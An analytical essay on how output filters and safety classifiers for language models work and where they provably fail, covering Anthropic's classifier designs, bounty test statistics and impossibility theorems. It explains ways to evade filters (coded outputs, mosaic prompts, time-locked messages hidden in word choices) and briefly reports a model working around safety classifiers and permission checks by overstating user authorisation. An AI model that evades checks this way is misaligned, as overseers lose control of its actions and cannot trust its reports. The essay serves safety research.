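During training, the classifier learns from the label of the complete reply. At each token, the penalty for its score s is −ln s if the reply is harmful and −ln(1 − s) if it is harmless. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a penalty of 0.11 on a harmful reply and 2.30 on a harmless one. In one version, the researchers replace s with the highest score so far, since the system can't undo a decision to stop. They found that this version worked better.

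As with ChatGPT's banned names, the user may already have read part of a reply before the system stops it. The system also has to stop the reply promptly once the classifier flags it. In Anthropic's first large test, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

### The rules, the network and actual harm

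The written rules, the network trained on examples of those rules, and the harm predicate H each define forbidden text, and these definitions can differ in several ways.

| Reply | Rules forbid it? | Network flags it? | Harmful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions for making a nerve agent | yes | yes | yes | blocked |
| The same instructions in a form that the network doesn't recognise | yes | no | yes | harm gets through |
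| Advice to a diabetic to stop taking insulin | no | no | yes | harm gets through |
| An explanation of how bleach works | no | yes | no | needless block |
| Purification advice for a licensed laboratory | yes | yes | no | needless block |

The network's classification alone determines which replies have probability zero. More training could correct the errors in the disguised instructions and bleach cases, where the network departs from the rules. It wouldn't help in the insulin and laboratory cases, where the network follows the rules but the rules miss the harm or forbid something useful. The laboratory case is especially difficult because the same text would be dangerous if other people had it.

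### What a forced refusal guarantees

*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about the limits of such a filter. The paper compares two ways of using a classifier that reads prompts. The first replaces the reply with a refusal whenever the classifier flags the prompt. The second puts a written warning in front of the prompt and lets the model answer. The theorem shows that if the second system must also refuse every flagged prompt, it gives every output the same probability as the first system does, and so carries the same risk.

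The proof has two cases. If the classifier flags the prompt, both systems refuse, and the risk is zero. If it doesn't, both systems run the same model on the same prompt, and the risk is the same as without a classifier. The total risk is therefore the model's original risk on the prompts that the classifier misses, and enforcing refusals perfectly does not reduce it.

In their tests, the researchers' own classifier, GuardAdvisor, was right about 86% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones. If those rates held for a service where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, then out of a million prompts, forced refusals would stop about 860 of the 1,000 harmful ones and let 140 through to the model. They would also block about 49,000 harmless prompts, or 57 for every harmful one blocked. The number of harmless prompts blocked might be lower, because the accuracy figures also count a correct verdict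 with a bad explanation as an error. But the calculation shows why a classifier for a popular chatbot needs a false positive rate far below 5%. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, caught 96% of the harmful prompts in the same tests but passed only 57% of the harmless ones.

If the system only warns the model, the theorem's second part allows for extra risk, up to the probability that the model ignores the warning. Softmax keeps that probability above zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that it falls to zero if the decoder forces a single key token of the refusal and then lets the model write freely. That seems wrong, since a model forced to begin with "Sorry" can still continue with "but here is how". The probability reaches zero only if the decoder forces the whole refusal.

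### The first human tests

For the first test, Sharma and colleagues used HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. The attackers had to use one technique to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours on the test, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

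To grade the answers, a language model listed the details that a full answer should contain, and a program counted how many each answer included. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's. Excluding the report that depended on the programming error, nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model gave, nobody succeeded on more than six.

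The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In automated tests, this version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the results of those attacks are only indirect evidence about the practical version.

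### Reading the reply together with the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues found in further testing that some harm cannot be detected from the reply alone, a weakness that more training examples could not fully fix. One example is an assistant that answers "yes" to a question about a double dose of warfarin.

Attacks of this general type also make the model worse at its task. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. This did not reassure the researchers much, because the gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find other attacks that reduce accuracy less.

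Anthropic's solution is an exchange classifier. It processes the prompt first, then checks the reply against that prompt in batches of tokens as the model generates them. The filter b(y) therefore becomes b(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the reply.

To compare designs, the researchers again paid people to attack them, this time with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack technique as a serious failure of the design if it got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also includes two later designs of theirs that use less compute.

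| System | Test queries | Serious failures | Failures per million queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

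The exchange classifier failed about half as often as the older system. Four techniques got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one technique did so with the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

These are small numbers, though. If the two systems were equally robust and failures occurred at random, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it uses information that a classifier of replies alone doesn't have.

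### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller one in front of it. The small classifier reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10% of traffic. The larger one then decides whether to block. If the small classifier costs a third as much per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

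of what the large one would cost alone. Other technical improvements brought the cost down much further.

The first stage can have a low threshold because a false alarm there uses only a little extra computation and doesn't bother the user. Its false negatives matter more because the second stage never receives an exchange that the first one clears. The whole system therefore can't catch more harmful exchanges than the first stage does. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second blocks 95% of those, the system blocks about 93%.

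According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first classifier identifies only the text's topic, such as biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, then assesses the risk.

Anthropic's final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds very little computation. As Claude processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score z, which it converts into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since Claude already computes the activations, the probe adds only the multiplications and additions. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, the researchers calculate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

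Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate:

- **Averaging.** A single odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless reply. The researchers therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens. With a window of four, scores of −3, −3, 5 and −3 average −1, which is on the harmless side of zero.
- **Weighting.** Harmful and harmless replies often begin in the same way. If half of the training replies that begin "Toad soup" are recipes, ordinary training pushes the score for those two words towards 0.5, though they give nothing away. The researchers weight the penalty at each token by e raised to its averaged score. If that score is −4 at the beginning of a recipe and 4 at the dangerous part, the beginning gets only about 0.03% of the weight. The probe can then treat it as harmless and wait for something worse.

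The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either part because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads Claude's activations and the classifier reads the text, so they have less in common than two text classifiers would.

People spent about 1,700 hours attacking this system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

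The researchers also ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries, whereas the first generation had added refusals on 0.38%. Most of that improvement came before the newest design, since their version of the older pair of classifiers already refused only 0.073%. The 0.05% includes any queries that the system was right to flag, so it isn't a false positive rate.

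### What a test without failures shows

Testing can put an upper limit on a classifier's failure rate, but only under certain conditions. Suppose each attempt to get harmful text past a filter succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, one sets this chance to 5%:

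(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a more general formula that also works when some attempts succeed. Here it gives a much looser limit of 4.3%.

With one success in n attempts, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. For the final system in the table, that is 4.7/198,000, or 24 serious failures per million queries, which is more than the 18.7 measured for the oldest system. The newest system is probably more robust than the oldest, but the counts alone don't prove it. If the newest system's true rate were 18.7 per million, it would have had at most one failure about 12% of the time.

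The formula also applies to the 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. If success were equally likely in every hour, we could be 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,700/3, or about 570, hours of such work on average. One person working full time would reach that total in about 14 weeks. This may well deter an amateur, but a well-funded group could assign ten people to it.

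None of these calculations fits the tests perfectly, because the attempts weren't independent. An attacker typically tries a hundred variations on one idea, and if the idea is bad, they all fail. Ten thousand such queries are therefore weaker evidence about the filter than ten thousand unrelated ones would be.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. In Cunningham and colleagues' reward programme, no technique got the two-stage system to answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. No analysis of the programme's 569,000 queries could have ruled this out. And once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the 3/n bound does not apply to attempts that copy it.

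### A bound on unnecessary interventions

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) prove a different kind of guarantee for a learned filter that masks individual tokens. At each step, a classifier estimates V, the probability that the reply will end up safe if the model continues as usual, and the filter removes every token that would bring V below a threshold c.

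Suppose a model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time. It begins 90% of its replies with A, and 98% of those end safely. It begins the other 10% with B, and only 18% of those end safely. With c = 0.2, the mask removes B, and the share of unsafe replies falls from 10% to 2%.

The mask also removes the safe replies that begin with B. They make up 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 of all replies, or 2% of the safe ones. The theorem puts a limit on this loss. If p is the model's original probability of a safe reply, the share of safe replies that the mask disturbs is at most

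c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p,

averaged over the prompts that lead to safe replies. Here the limit is 0.25 × 0.111, or 2.8%.

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, as the model writes. Among replies that end safely, these odds stay the same on average from one token to the next. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches k times its starting value to at most 1/k. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9. For V to fall below 0.2, they would have to rise above 4 to 1, which is 36 times as high, so the chance of this is at most 1/36, or about 2.8%.

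So the theorem bounds false positives but not false negatives. The researchers prove two other guarantees about harm. On every prompt, the masked model is at least as likely to reply safely as the original, and every text the mask allows has a probability of at least c of ending safely. The first guarantee doesn't specify how large the improvement is, and the second is weak if c is low. With c = 0.2, it ensures only a 20% chance of a safe ending. Raising c strengthens the second guarantee but interferes with more safe replies.

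The proofs assume that V is exactly right, which can't be guaranteed for any trained classifier. Einbinder and colleagues therefore choose c by testing it on a separate collection of safe replies, so that the mask alters no more than a chosen share of them. The limit then holds for new prompts of the same kind. A practical shortcut weakens the safety guarantee because it can allow tokens that the rule forbids. The program draws a limited number of candidate tokens, and if all of them fall below the threshold, it uses the best one anyway.

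In one experiment with three sets of prompts, the method raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 93.5%, 76% to 93.5% and 86% to 92.5%. These gains are worthwhile, but the settings allowed the method to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of safe replies, respectively.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable and Mythos

Anthropic now sells its most capable model in two versions with different filters. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards. A filter can't determine from a text whether a licensed laboratory will use it, but a company can check its customers before it chooses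 their filter.

The classifiers now cover much more than weapons. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers on Fable 5 flagged prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

Fable also doesn't always refuse when a classifier flags a prompt. It can hand the prompt to a less capable Claude model as a fallback, which helps an innocent user more than a refusal would. But the theorem about forced refusals doesn't apply in that case, because a flagged prompt then carries the weaker model's risk instead of none. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

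In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July. They came back with a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). That figure covers only this technique. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

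Users soon noticed the false positives. paddo writes that many thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent after its return, until an outside tester found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches on biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic expected the biggest difference on everyday questions, such as how to understand symptoms or lab results.

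Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the company deliberately set a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and accepted that the classifiers would block some benign requests. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. One effect of the safeguards was a lower score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. On this gap, paddo notes that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards had interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

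Anthropic also reports in the card that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is reassuring to the extent that its testers tried what real attackers would try, but experts beat the two-stage system, which is a reason for caution.

Anthropic also reports that, while monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Tests with human attackers don't cover this problem. It occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own.

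## Proofs about what output filters cannot detect

Anthropic's tests bound how often its classifiers fail, but they can't show whether a better classifier could avoid failing at all. Several theorems show that for some definitions of harm, no filter rule b can match the harm predicate H on every output, however much training data or computing power the developer has. The proofs are fairly short, but it is harder to judge how well their assumptions fit real systems.

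### Programs whose behaviour no filter can predict

Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can block every program that deletes a user's files and allow every program that doesn't. They base this on Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to yes/no questions about what a program does rather than how its text looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no algorithm can give the right answer for all of them.

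The following program shows where the difficulty comes from:

```
n = 1
while not special(n):
    n = n + 1
deleteFile("thesis.docx")
```

The program tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number passes the test `special`, and then it deletes a file. If the number must be a multiple of 7 above 1,000, the program stops at 1,001 and deletes the file. If the number must be both even and odd, the program runs forever and deletes nothing. With a harder test, the filter would have to solve a mathematical problem to find out whether the program is harmful.

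Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a proof by contradiction. Applied to the file filter, it has four steps:

1. Suppose a filter F always gives the right verdict.
2. Write a program P that runs F on P's own text. (Programs can do this by including a copy of themselves.)
3. If F's verdict is "harmless", P deletes a file. If the verdict is "harmful", P stops without doing anything.
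4. F is wrong about P in both cases, so no such filter exists.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove that no filter can block every false sentence of arithmetic while allowing every true one. An exact filter does exist if the sentences are limited to those that involve addition but not multiplication.

### Exact filters and sound filters

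Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is right about every program, but it allows a sound filter, which never releases a forbidden program and may block harmless ones. The table compares filters for a simple programming language in which `deleteFile` is the only way to delete anything.

| Filter | Harmful programs that get through | Harmless programs that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | all | none |
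| Block everything | none | all |
| Block any program that contains `deleteFile` | none | those that contain the command but never reach it |
| Block exactly the programs that delete a file | no such filter exists | no such filter exists |

The third filter is sound and useful. Type constraints on generated code work similarly, by enforcing a stricter rule that a computer can check.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every possible text and no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, every sound filter blocks infinitely many permitted texts. Suppose a sound filter wrongly blocked only 500 texts. A developer could list those 500 as exceptions, and the filter would then correctly decide which texts are forbidden, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for any finite number.

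A filter that wrongly blocks infinitely many harmless programs may still rarely block one that users request. If a million harmless programs made up 99.9% of what users requested, a filter that allowed only those million would be sound and would wrongly block at most 0.1% of requests. Amer and colleagues show that a sound filter with an error rate this low exists for any rule and any pattern of use. But no general procedure can construct it, because that requires finding out which of the common programs are harmless.

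The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to real models, because their outputs have a maximum length. There are only finitely many texts of up to 1,000 tokens, so a table with the right verdict for each one exists in principle. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would have about 10^4,505 entries. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't cover real computers, because their length and memory are limited, but argue that it is still a good guide, since malware writers have evaded detection programs for decades.

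Controlling a program while it runs can be easier than predicting from its text what it will do. No filter can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but an operating system can refuse every deletion when the program attempts it. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact if the developer can list the harmful actions and the monitor sees every action in time to stop it. Such a monitor doesn't help if the harm comes from a person reading the model's output.

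In a related result, Melo and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a given test. But a filter that replaces failing outputs with a fixed refusal can enforce the test, as long as the model and the test always finish running. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the test.

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of outputs specify the error rate they allow, the pattern of use, and the kind of attacker. China's 90% pass rate is a rule of this general type, although it doesn't specify an attacker. Amer and colleagues also warn that a filter that blocks too much isn't necessarily safe. A filter that blocks all code resembling malicious software could also block the code a hospital needs to detect an attack.

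### Forbidden text in code

Rice's theorem doesn't cover texts of limited length, so Glukhov and colleagues prove another theorem that does. It concerns outputs that the model has encoded. An encoding here is any rule that turns each possible text into a possible text and never turns two different texts into the same one, so the reader can always reverse it.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- If a text is forbidden, its coded form is also forbidden for any reader who can decode it.
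- The model can apply any code that a user describes.
- The filter sees only the output, and it doesn't know which codes the reader knows.

It follows that the filter must either forbid every output or permit every output.

Suppose a model can give only four replies, and the filter is meant to forbid one of them, "Boil the toad". The table shows three codes, each swapping this reply with a different harmless one.

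| Reply before coding | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boil the toad | Hello | Thanks | Goodbye |
| Hello | Boil the toad | Hello | Hello |
| Thanks | Thanks | Boil the toad | Thanks |
| Goodbye | Goodbye | Goodbye | Boil the toad |

For a reader who knows code 1, "Hello" may mean "Boil the toad", so the filter has to forbid "Hello". Codes 2 and 3 rule out "Thanks" and "Goodbye" in the same way, which leaves no reply the filter can permit. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible codes for four replies, and each reply stands for "Boil the toad" in six of them. The output alone therefore doesn't show whether it is harmful, and the filter must either permit all four replies or forbid all four.

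The same argument works for any number of strings, since there is always a code that swaps a forbidden string with a permitted one. Amer and colleagues explain that this is compatible with their finding that an exact filter exists whenever outputs have a maximum length. Their finding concerns a fixed set of forbidden strings, whereas in the theorem about codes the set depends on what the reader can decode.

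### Does a code carry the content itself?

Under the theorem, "Hello" is forbidden because somebody might have arranged for it to mean something else. This standard is very strict, since "Hello" is harmless to nearly everyone who reads it. As with the medical assistant that can only answer "yes" or "no", the harm depends on context that the filter doesn't have.

A filter that also reads the prompt can often detect the user's description of the code. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, says that the theorem doesn't apply to filters that use both the prompt and the output. Anthropic's exchange classifier, which is this type of filter, may still fail to recognise a complicated code, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

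The three codes in the table have another weakness. To describe code 1 to the model, a user has to write "Boil the toad", so the user already knows the forbidden text. The same is true of any code a user designs to turn one particular text into one particular harmless sentence, because the code itself contains the text. The model's reply tells the user nothing new, so the filter hasn't failed in any way that matters.

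A general-purpose code works even if the user doesn't know the answer in advance. Suppose the user numbers the four replies from 0 to 3 and asks the model to replace its reply with the one two places down the list, returning to the top after the last one. "Boil the toad" becomes "Thanks", and the user can reverse the step to recover the original reply. Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to need codes like this, since they usually don't know what the model would have written.

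Moving down the list always produces a readable reply because all four replies are readable. But most strings of letters are gibberish. There are about 10^57 strings of 40 letters and spaces. Even if 10^24 of them were sensible English, a code that scattered texts at random would produce sensible English only about once in 10^33 attempts. A filter can block the resulting gibberish, but it would also block some harmless outputs, such as random passwords and text in languages it can't process.

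The assumption that the model can apply any code is also too strong if taken literally, because describing most codes for texts of realistic length would require a table that lists every text. But the proof needs only enough codes to connect each permitted text with a forbidden one, and fairly simple codes can do that. In 2023, the researchers noted that language models often made arithmetic mistakes, which would cause errors in the coding. A model that can run programs avoids this problem for any code that a short program can carry out.

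The theorem is therefore a good reason not to trust a filter that checks only the output and lets unreadable text through. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a filter that blocks unreadable text, unless there is a general-purpose code that produces ordinary sentences.

### Permitted outputs that add up to a forbidden one

A filter's guarantee covers each output separately, but users can ask more than one question. Suppose a company's assistant may give the total pay of any group of five or more employees, but not the salary of any one person. A user asks for the total for a team of ten and gets £500,000. In another chat, the user asks for the total for everyone on the team except Anna and gets £440,000. The rule allows both answers, but together they show that Anna earns £60,000.

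In symbols, b(y₁) = 1 and b(y₂) = 1, but anyone with both outputs can work out information that b was meant to block. Glukhov and colleagues call requests that exploit this "mosaic prompts". One of their examples is a malicious program whose parts all have ordinary uses. A better classifier can't solve this if it judges each part alone, because each part is harmless alone. The problem affects rules about a text's form as well as its meaning. Filtering prompts often doesn't help either, because the requests are as harmless as the answers.

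Glukhov and colleagues conclude that, to prevent such leaks completely, a filter on outputs can in the worst case permit only one string. If a system has k permitted outputs, each reply can convey at most log₂ k bits of information, which is 10 bits for 1,024 outputs and one bit for two. A page of 2,000 characters takes about 16,000 bits to store, so in principle 16,000 answers of "yes" or "no" could convey the whole page. Replies convey no information only if the system always gives the same output.

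This worst case assumes that the model cooperates, that nobody notices thousands of strange questions, and that the user knows how the parts fit together. A model that is allowed to write all 26 letters has in some sense released every English text, but a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The risk is therefore greatest when the parts are hard to find and easy to combine.

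A service could check a user's whole history instead of one reply at a time, which would catch the two questions about Anna's team. The user could get around this by opening a second account or asking another company's model one of the questions, so that no single history would contain both answers.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a guarantee that limits the forbidden information a user can be expected to gain over k interactions. The system adds randomness to its answers to stay within the limit. The salary assistant, for example, could add a random error to every total. The limit has to cover all the interactions together, because a user could otherwise ask the same question 100 times and average the answers. If the errors were independent, this would make the typical error ten times smaller. The guarantee keeps the expected total leakage small but doesn't make any leak impossible.

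### A closed list of approved outputs

Glukhov and colleagues describe a filter that avoids many of these problems. People approve a fixed list of outputs in advance, and the filter blocks everything else. For an assistant that summarises emails, the list might contain 200 templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] at [time]", and a language model would only choose the template that fits best.

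The filter can check an output by looking it up in the list of 200 templates, and people can read the whole list before the assistant goes into use. Coded text is unlikely to pass, because it would have to match a template by chance. But the choice of template can convey up to 7.6 bits per reply, so the list alone doesn't prevent leaks over many replies.

To deal with that as well, a company could also restrict the prompts to a fixed list and always give the same answer to the same prompt. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the company could then replace the language model with a table of prompts and answers. In principle, people could check every combination of answers, but 200 templates allow 200⁵, or 320 billion, sequences of five replies. At one second per sequence, one person would need about 10,000 years.

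The main drawback is that the assistant can do very little. It can report that someone wants a meeting, but it can't explain a contract or answer a question that nobody anticipated. The list also guarantees that each template is acceptable, but not that the model chooses the right one. For example, the assistant could use an approved template to announce a meeting that the sender had just cancelled.

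If a template has a blank for an email's subject, the sender can put any text there, just as a model can put any text in a free-text field of a JSON object. Glukhov and colleagues suggest storing the contents of the blanks separately, so that the next program or model in the chain receives only the template. They see closed lists as most useful inside larger systems, where a template could pass limited information from an untrusted email to a tool that must not follow the email's instructions.

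### A message that takes a set time to read

The theorem about codes doesn't rule out a filter that blocks text it can't decode. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a theorem about harmful content inside ordinary-looking text. The theorem holds even if the user and the model share no secret code and the filter uses more computing power than the model.

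The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, and repeats this t times. The creator chooses n as the product of two secret prime numbers and can use them to find the answer without doing all t squarings.

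For example, let n = 7 × 11 = 77, let the starting number be 2, and let t = 10. The solver's results are

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16,

so the solution is 16. The creator knows the primes and calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By a rule of number theory, the creator can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by 60, which is 4. The solution is therefore 2⁴ = 16. With numbers this small, the solver would soon notice that the results repeat. A real puzzle uses primes with hundreds of digits, and the solver knows of no better method than doing every step.

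Ball and colleagues hide such a puzzle in the random choices a language model makes as it writes. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" at one point and "fast" or "quickly" at another. A random number generator normally makes these choices, but a specially built model could use them to encode a puzzle and an encrypted message that only the puzzle's solution unlocks. If the puzzle looks random, the text looks exactly like the model's usual writing. Someone who knows the method can recover the choices from the text, solve the puzzle and read the message.

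Real models rarely choose between equally likely tokens, which makes the choices harder to recover. The construction solves this by carrying unused randomness over to the next token. Most of the construction is devoted to making the puzzle look random and the choices recoverable.

### What the theorem claims

Ball and colleagues represent harm with a measure h, which gives each output a number, with zero for harmless text. Their theorem has the following form. For every model M, every prompt x and every harm measure h, there exist a model M′ and a harm measure h′ such that:

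- M′ takes a similar amount of time to run as M;
- h′ rates nearly all of the outputs in which M′ hides a harmful message as harmful;
- h′ agrees with h on nearly all of M's replies to x;
- no filter within a certain time limit can distinguish those outputs of M′ from M's replies to x noticeably better than by guessing.

M's replies also have to vary enough, since a model that always writes the same text has no random choices to hide anything in. The filter's time limit grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, while the model's running time grows much more slowly, so a filter can run far longer than the model and still fail.

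M′ and h′ come before the filter in this statement, so the same M′ gets past every filter that runs within the time limit. A developer can't solve the problem by trying a different filter, or even by learning exactly how M′ works, because the filter would still need too much time to solve the puzzle. But M′ and h′ come after M, so the theorem proves only that someone could build a model that hides messages in its word choices, not that M or any model on the market does so.

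The harm measure is artificial too. It can solve the puzzle because it represents a text's eventual effect on the world, and the theorem doesn't limit how long that effect takes. In the formal proof, the puzzle is so long that no human reader could solve it either, and it's hard to see how a message that nobody can read would harm anyone. Ball and colleagues note that a shorter puzzle would also work, but then the theorem covers only faster filters. If the puzzle takes t steps to solve, the theorem covers filters that take up to about t^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and a reader needed a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take up to about a million steps. It wouldn't cover a filter that could run for as long as the reader, because that filter could solve the puzzle.

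### Harm that is easy to judge

The theorem's most important limit, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, is that it matters only when it is difficult to determine whether an output is harmful. When this is easy, an output filter is trivial to build. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients. A filter might have to work out the consequences of the whole plan to detect this.

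| Output | How hard it is to judge | What the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|
| A reply that contains a listed slur | A program can check it at once | Nothing, since a simple filter works |
| Plain instructions for making a weapon | An expert can tell by reading them | Nothing, though a classifier may still make mistakes |
| A business plan with hidden discrimination | It may take a long analysis | A fast filter might fail, but the theorem doesn't prove it |
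| An ordinary-looking text with a time-locked message | It takes as long as the puzzle | No filter within the time limit can detect it |

Most failures of Anthropic's classifiers belong in the second row. They are errors by a trained network, and this theorem neither explains them nor shows that they are permanent.

The giant table of verdicts shows only that an exact filter exists. Amer and colleagues note that, by Ball and colleagues' theorem, an efficient exact filter need not exist.

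Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concentrates on a companion theorem that a filter that reads only prompts can fail if it uses much less computing power than the model. Greg Gluch told the magazine that the researchers had asked whether one can align a model from the outside, without understanding how it works inside, and that the answer was no. The article's conclusion that there will always be a way through any filter goes further than the proofs, which show that no filter of a certain speed works for every possible model. A filter for one particular model could still work, and a filter for harm that is easy to judge certainly can.

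Ball and colleagues argue in an earlier version of their paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), that a developer can't leave the thinking to one system and the decisions about safety to another. In the 2026 version, they recommend that government auditors have access to a model's weights and that companies use at least as much computing power for safety as for capability. Recommending access is reasonable, since an auditor who could examine how M′ chooses its words might find the hidden puzzle. But the theorem doesn't show that access would be enough, because people can't simply read a network's weights. Equal computing power wouldn't be enough, since the theorem about outputs covers filters that run longer than the model.

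### How secure the assumption is

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. Ball and colleagues say there is no formal proof that repeated squaring must be done one step at a time, and they rely on decades of experience with the method in cryptography. Their assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, an assumption that was enough to prove that no fast token-by-token model can always match the filtered distribution g. If P equaled NP, a computer could quickly find the secret primes and use the puzzle creator's shortcut.

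A large quantum computer could also find the primes. Ball and colleagues mention newer time-lock puzzles that researchers hope will resist quantum computers, based on a problem called learning with errors. But they prove their theorem only for puzzles that use repeated squaring. Their proof requires a puzzle that looks completely random, and they leave open whether it would work with the newer ones. If someone found a fast way to do repeated squaring, the proof would no longer support the theorem, but that alone wouldn't show how to build a filter that works.
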